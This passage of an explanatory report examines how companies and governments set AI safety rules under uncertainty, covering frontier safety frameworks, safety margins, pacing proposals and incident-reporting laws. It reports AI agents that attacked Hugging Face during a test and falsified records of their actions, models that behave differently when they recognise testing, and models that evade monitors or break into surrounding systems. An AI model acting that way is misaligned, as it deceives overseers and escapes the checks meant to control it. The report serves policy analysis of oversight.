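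Resilience is attractive mainly because the same defence can work against many causes of harm. A company that can restore its data from backups is safer from a team of agents, a human hacker and a fire. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that if AI incidents become a lasting problem, a country's gain from AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after it has paid for them. Bengio and colleagues made resilience a separate research area in the Singapore Consensus in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

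The travel company could prepare for a more capable team in this way without predicting what the team would do. If it runs 20,000 assistants and lets each spend £500 a day without approval, together they could spend £10 million a day. A combined limit of £200,000 a day would cap the loss however the assistants came to act together, but it would also block legitimate bookings on a busy day.

No company can set such limits for everyone else's agents. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare the problem to a fishing fleet that receives a warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, and the ten that carry on return with all the fish. Next time, fewer boats may turn back. Similarly, an assistant that holds only the seats it needs may lose seats to rivals that hold extra ones. Bariach and Law therefore want as much investment in the rules and incentives around agents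 as in the agents themselves.

One serious objection to relying on resilience is that slow adoption may not provide much extra time. Attackers can use AI against a hospital even if the hospital takes years to adopt it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they underestimated how quickly AI abilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing.

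They also claim that warnings will come while agents are still far from being able to do serious harm, and they say the incidents of 2026 support this. The attack on Hugging Face was such a warning, and the public reacted fiercely. But a warning helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI restarted its test less than two weeks after its own staff found a message board.

The other objection is that people cannot strengthen everything, so they still have to guess where the damage will occur. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this. They want defences against specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which somebody must first identify. Backups and spending limits can reduce the harm from some unforeseen events, but backups would not reverse an epidemic.

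### Measurement and its limits

A third group would try to reduce the uncertainty. Some known unknowns persist only because nobody has done the right experiment. For example, nobody knew how much worse nine Claude agents would be than one at writing safe hospital software until Srinivasan and colleagues measured it. Testers could study the question about teams in a similar way. Whenever a new model came out, they could give one agent and a team the same total budget and count the tasks that only the team completed. After a few models, there would be a trend.

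Testers would have to record how they got each result for such a trend to be interpretable. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues ask for reports that state the system's version, its environment, the task, the effort made to elicit its abilities and the criteria for success. These details matter because, as the earlier experiments on scaffolds show, changing the scaffold can move a score more than changing the model does. The Singapore Consensus also makes it a priority to test several agents together under attack. Commercial secrecy hinders such tests when the agents belong to different developers.

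People who hold the other positions also value measurement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers in the first round. People who favour restraint need measurements even more, to decide when to end the restraint.

But some measurements are becoming less trustworthy, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. When Apollo Research tested a version of Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it had the goals and values its developer intended. Teams of models may be even harder to test, because one model that recognises the test can alert the others.

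Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to help prevent. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test. To find out the most a large team of agents can do, testers have to give many agents hard tasks and few restrictions, which is close to the conditions that produced the attack. They therefore need to contain the experiment before they know how capable the team is, and have to either guess how strong the containment should be or assume the worst.

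## How companies and governments write rules under uncertainty

A rule needs a condition that someone can check, such as a test score, a date or an event. Nobody can yet predict what agents will do with new tools, with more unsupervised time or in groups, so companies and governments try to write conditions that will work whatever the agents do. They mainly use capability thresholds, safety margins with repeated tests, limits on pace, and duties to report incidents and undergo audits.

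### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A company can commit to a threshold without predicting when a model will reach it, but it has to know which ability is dangerous and be able to measure it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' policies share, including conditions for halting development and tests that aim to bring out a model's full ability.

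OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical level if it would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

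In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

This definition accounts for new tools and unsupervised work, but only for hacking. It describes a model that is equipped with tools and has to manage without a person. OpenAI also promises a new assessment when significant new features make the old one out of date, so a powerful new tool could trigger one. It pays much less attention to groups of models. It lists collusion between a model and the models that oversee it as a research subject, but none of its thresholds concerns what a group can do.

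It would be hard to set a threshold for group abilities under OpenAI's criteria, which require, among other things, that someone can measure an ability and describe how it would lead to severe harm. In 2025 OpenAI left the ability to carry out long attacks without direction as a research category, because it thought its account of the dangers was not mature enough. The criteria are sensible, since a company cannot enforce a threshold if it cannot tell when a system has crossed it. But they favour the dangers that people can measure best, which may not be the largest.

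The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" for individual models. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts. Early-warning tests are supposed to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Over the next two years, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company found it increasingly hard to tell when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer made the same promise to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible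 Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and Risk Reports. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, identifies flexibility as the basic principle of version 3.0. Mowshowitz objects that the new version broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. His objection is a strong one, because a threshold is most useful when it binds a company before it has a valuable model it wants to release. Flexibility does let a Risk Report discuss groups of agents or a new tool as soon as somebody sees a danger, without waiting for a measurable threshold, but outsiders can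 no longer predict what Anthropic will do.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its highest threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all the model's activity as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to selected users.

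The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, but the release came less than four weeks after the first warning. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so the threshold was not the only cause of the delay. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating.

In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it, and the rating two weeks later used the 2025 definition. OpenAI announced Astra's new safeguards in blog posts and a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests. The company was therefore still working out what the Critical level required when it already had a model that might have reached it.

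Even a detailed threshold leaves room for judgement. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system, but that the outside firm Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts also let Astra use up to 64 subagents (helpers that the main agent can direct), so the rating reflects what a team can do, although the threshold refers to a model. Repeating the tests without subagents would show how much they contributed.

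OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, advised by an internal safety group. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over how much expertise the company has kept for such decisions. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

A company that sets a threshold also assumes it can measure how well its safeguards work. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a test based on the July incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra also sometimes succeeded in evading OpenAI's monitors when told to do so. It therefore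 seemed less likely than Sol to misbehave, but its misbehavior was harder to detect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two more models rated Critical in cybersecurity, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement, which means that it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests.

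OpenAI sometimes holds a model back. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Knowing that a model is Critical is therefore not enough to predict whether OpenAI will release it.

### Safety margins and repeated tests

A model may cross a threshold between tests, or a test may understate what the model can do. To allow for both, a developer can keep a safety margin below the level of ability it considers dangerous.

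The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to set safety margins. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules for such models. The Code's safety margins must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier, either as a range of dates or as a probability distribution.

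Developers generally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that reports need revising if new integrations increase the risk, as connecting a model to a payment service might.

The Code lists all three known unknowns as sources of risk: the ability to use tools, the ability to operate autonomously, and interactions with other AI models and systems. It also lists a tendency to collude with other AI. Developers must consider these sources, but the Code doesn't specify how capable a group of AI systems must be before they have to act, and it leaves them to define their own risk tiers.

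OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian requirements, sets out the company's tiers. The tiers for loss of control depend on how well a model works on its own and whether it can evade monitoring. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement, and each tier describes a single model.

A developer can calculate a minimum margin, though the Code does not prescribe a formula. If ability doubles every *d* months and tests come every *t* months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) between tests. With doubling every four months and tests every six, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Suppose a company would consider an agent dangerous once its 50% time horizon reached 100 hours. To allow for growth alone, the company would have to act once it measured a horizon of about 35 hours. If its measurements could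 also be as low as half the true value, it would have to act at about 18 hours.

| Conditions | Growth to allow for | Total factor, with a twofold measurement error | Measured horizon at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months, doubling every four | 2.8 | 5.7 | 18 hours |
| Tests every three months, doubling every four | 1.7 | 3.4 | 30 hours |
| Tests every six months, and safeguards take two months to install | 4 | 8 | 13 hours |
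| Tests every six months, doubling every three | 4 | 8 | 13 hours |

If the company's measurements turn out to be accurate, acting at 18 hours starts its safeguards earlier than necessary, between four and ten months before the agent becomes dangerous. Testing every three months would reduce this to between four and seven months, so a company that wants a narrower margin has a reason to test more often.

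The calculation assumes that testers can measure the ability on a scale and that it grows fairly steadily. It does not work for an all-or-nothing test such as taking over AISI's hardest practice network, because multiplying GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero by 2.8 still gives zero. It also does not work for groups yet, because nobody knows how fast the extra ability from working together is growing.

OpenAI uses a simpler margin that does not require a growth rate. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. With Astra, stronger evidence followed within 25 days. One case is not enough to tell how often this caution is necessary, but the approach is useful for abilities that testers find hard to quantify.

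### Waiting periods and limits on pace

Developers can keep the same margin with fewer tests if ability grows more slowly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a voluntary slowdown that summer. The company paused for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, while it studied smaller runs and strengthened its monitoring. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that alone accepts such delays and extra computing may fall behind its rivals, which is the main argument for legal limits on the pace of development.

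In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law that would make a developer with a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The law, which has not been enacted, would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

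The wait is mainly a response to the second known unknown, because a model that helps build its successor may do long stretches of research with little supervision. Researchers could keep working with the old model, so the wait would delay progress by less than its full length. If the new model made research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days would delay progress by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. For a 90-day wait, the delay would be 15 days if the new model made research 20% faster, 45 days if it doubled the speed, and 81 days if it made research ten times as fast. The delay would be longest when AI was speeding up research most, which is also when people would have the least time to notice a mistake without the wait.

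A regulator would have to define "much stronger", or a developer might avoid Amodei's wait by improving its model in many small steps. The wait also helps only if people use it to look for problems. The first signs of trouble appeared 60 days before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI noticed many of them only afterwards. The wait would apply to each new model, so it would address problems that arise in groups only if testers spent some of the time running many copies together.

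The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and says most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. If capabilities doubled every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time.

Enforcing a limit on growth would also require better measurements than anyone has. METR's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is so uncertain that a regulator could hardly prove the next model was twice as capable. The regulator could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training, but better methods or new tools can make models more capable without using more computing power.

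Another part of the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would not depend on anyone predicting a model's abilities, and a court could apply it whether the harm came from one of a company's agents or 1,000. It would be harder to apply if the agents came from several developers, because the court would have to divide the blame.

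Two other proposals are before Congress. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

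*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for example by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Parts of the plan could have that effect, since risk assessments and outside tests cost a small company proportionally more. The accusation fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would most affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would give their rivals time to catch up.

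### Incident reports and audits

Governments can also require companies to report what has already gone wrong. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main state laws.

| State law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty to reveal problems |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
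| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. All three laws also concern safety frameworks, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

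Incident reports can provide evidence about any of the three known unknowns, and even about unknown unknowns, because a company can report an event that nobody had thought to test for. But the law has to define which events count. California's definition mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

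The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would probably have to qualify under the rule on deception. OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions, but lawyers could argue over whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe. A law that covers only severe harm can miss the incidents that would give the most useful warning.

The length of the deadline also matters less than the event it is counted from. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible for the attack. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 23 July and a 15-day deadline by 4 August, both after the attack was over. OpenAI's staff had noticed a message board on 27 June, and a report within 72 hours of that would have arrived 11 days before the attack. But the agents had done little visible harm by then, so the discovery would probably not have counted as a critical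 incident. To get warnings that early, a government would need to collect reports of near misses.

Audits are better suited to checking whether a company keeps its promises than to finding what those promises leave out. If a company promises only to test models individually, an auditor could find that it kept every promise even though it never tested a group of models. Yearly audits would also lag behind abilities that double every few months. GovAI says companies' frameworks were a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act, and laws based on these frameworks can have the same gaps.

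### Objections that rules come too late or too early

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to OpenAI's thresholds for hacking. To reach the High level, a model has to automate attacks or the discovery of flaws, but AI could make human hackers much more effective before it could automate their work. The essay also calls the Critical threshold extremely high.

The July incident supports the view that serious trouble can start below the top threshold, because OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved Critical. But a lower threshold might not have prevented the attack, because the more important gap was in which activities the safeguards covered. GPT-5.6 Sol was already rated High, and at that level the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use. OpenAI admits that its monitoring at the time did not cover all the runs in which models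 used tools. The agents were also taking a test, which a company might not count as "use".

OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all training and tests that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises the company's safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. This lets a company isolate a model before it knows exactly what the model can do.

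Others object that such rules burden developers and users because of dangers that may never occur. Some of this burden is real. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This could slow or stop long-running tasks, even those unrelated to cybersecurity.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate monitor can stop far more legitimate tasks than attacks. Suppose one task in 100,000 is an attempted attack, and a monitor stops 90% of attacks and 0.1% of legitimate tasks. In 10 million tasks, it would stop 90 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate tasks, or roughly 110 for every attack stopped. That may be worthwhile if each attack could shut down a hospital and each false alarm delays someone by five minutes, but it wouldn't be if the monitor mostly prevented minor nuisances.

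Some rules are more speculative than others. OpenAI imposed the final safeguards after seeing Astra break into well-defended software, so the danger was already demonstrated. A rule based on what groups of agents might do next year has much less evidence behind it, which is a reason to start with requirements that cost little and are easy to reverse. For example, a government could require any company that runs more than 1,000 agents at once to record the messages between them and to separate agents that don't need to communicate.

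Agents are easy to count, whereas nobody can yet measure a group's ability well enough to set a threshold for it. But the number of agents is only a rough guide to danger. The rule would apply to 20,000 travel assistants that can only look up train times, but not to 50 highly capable agents attacking a bank.
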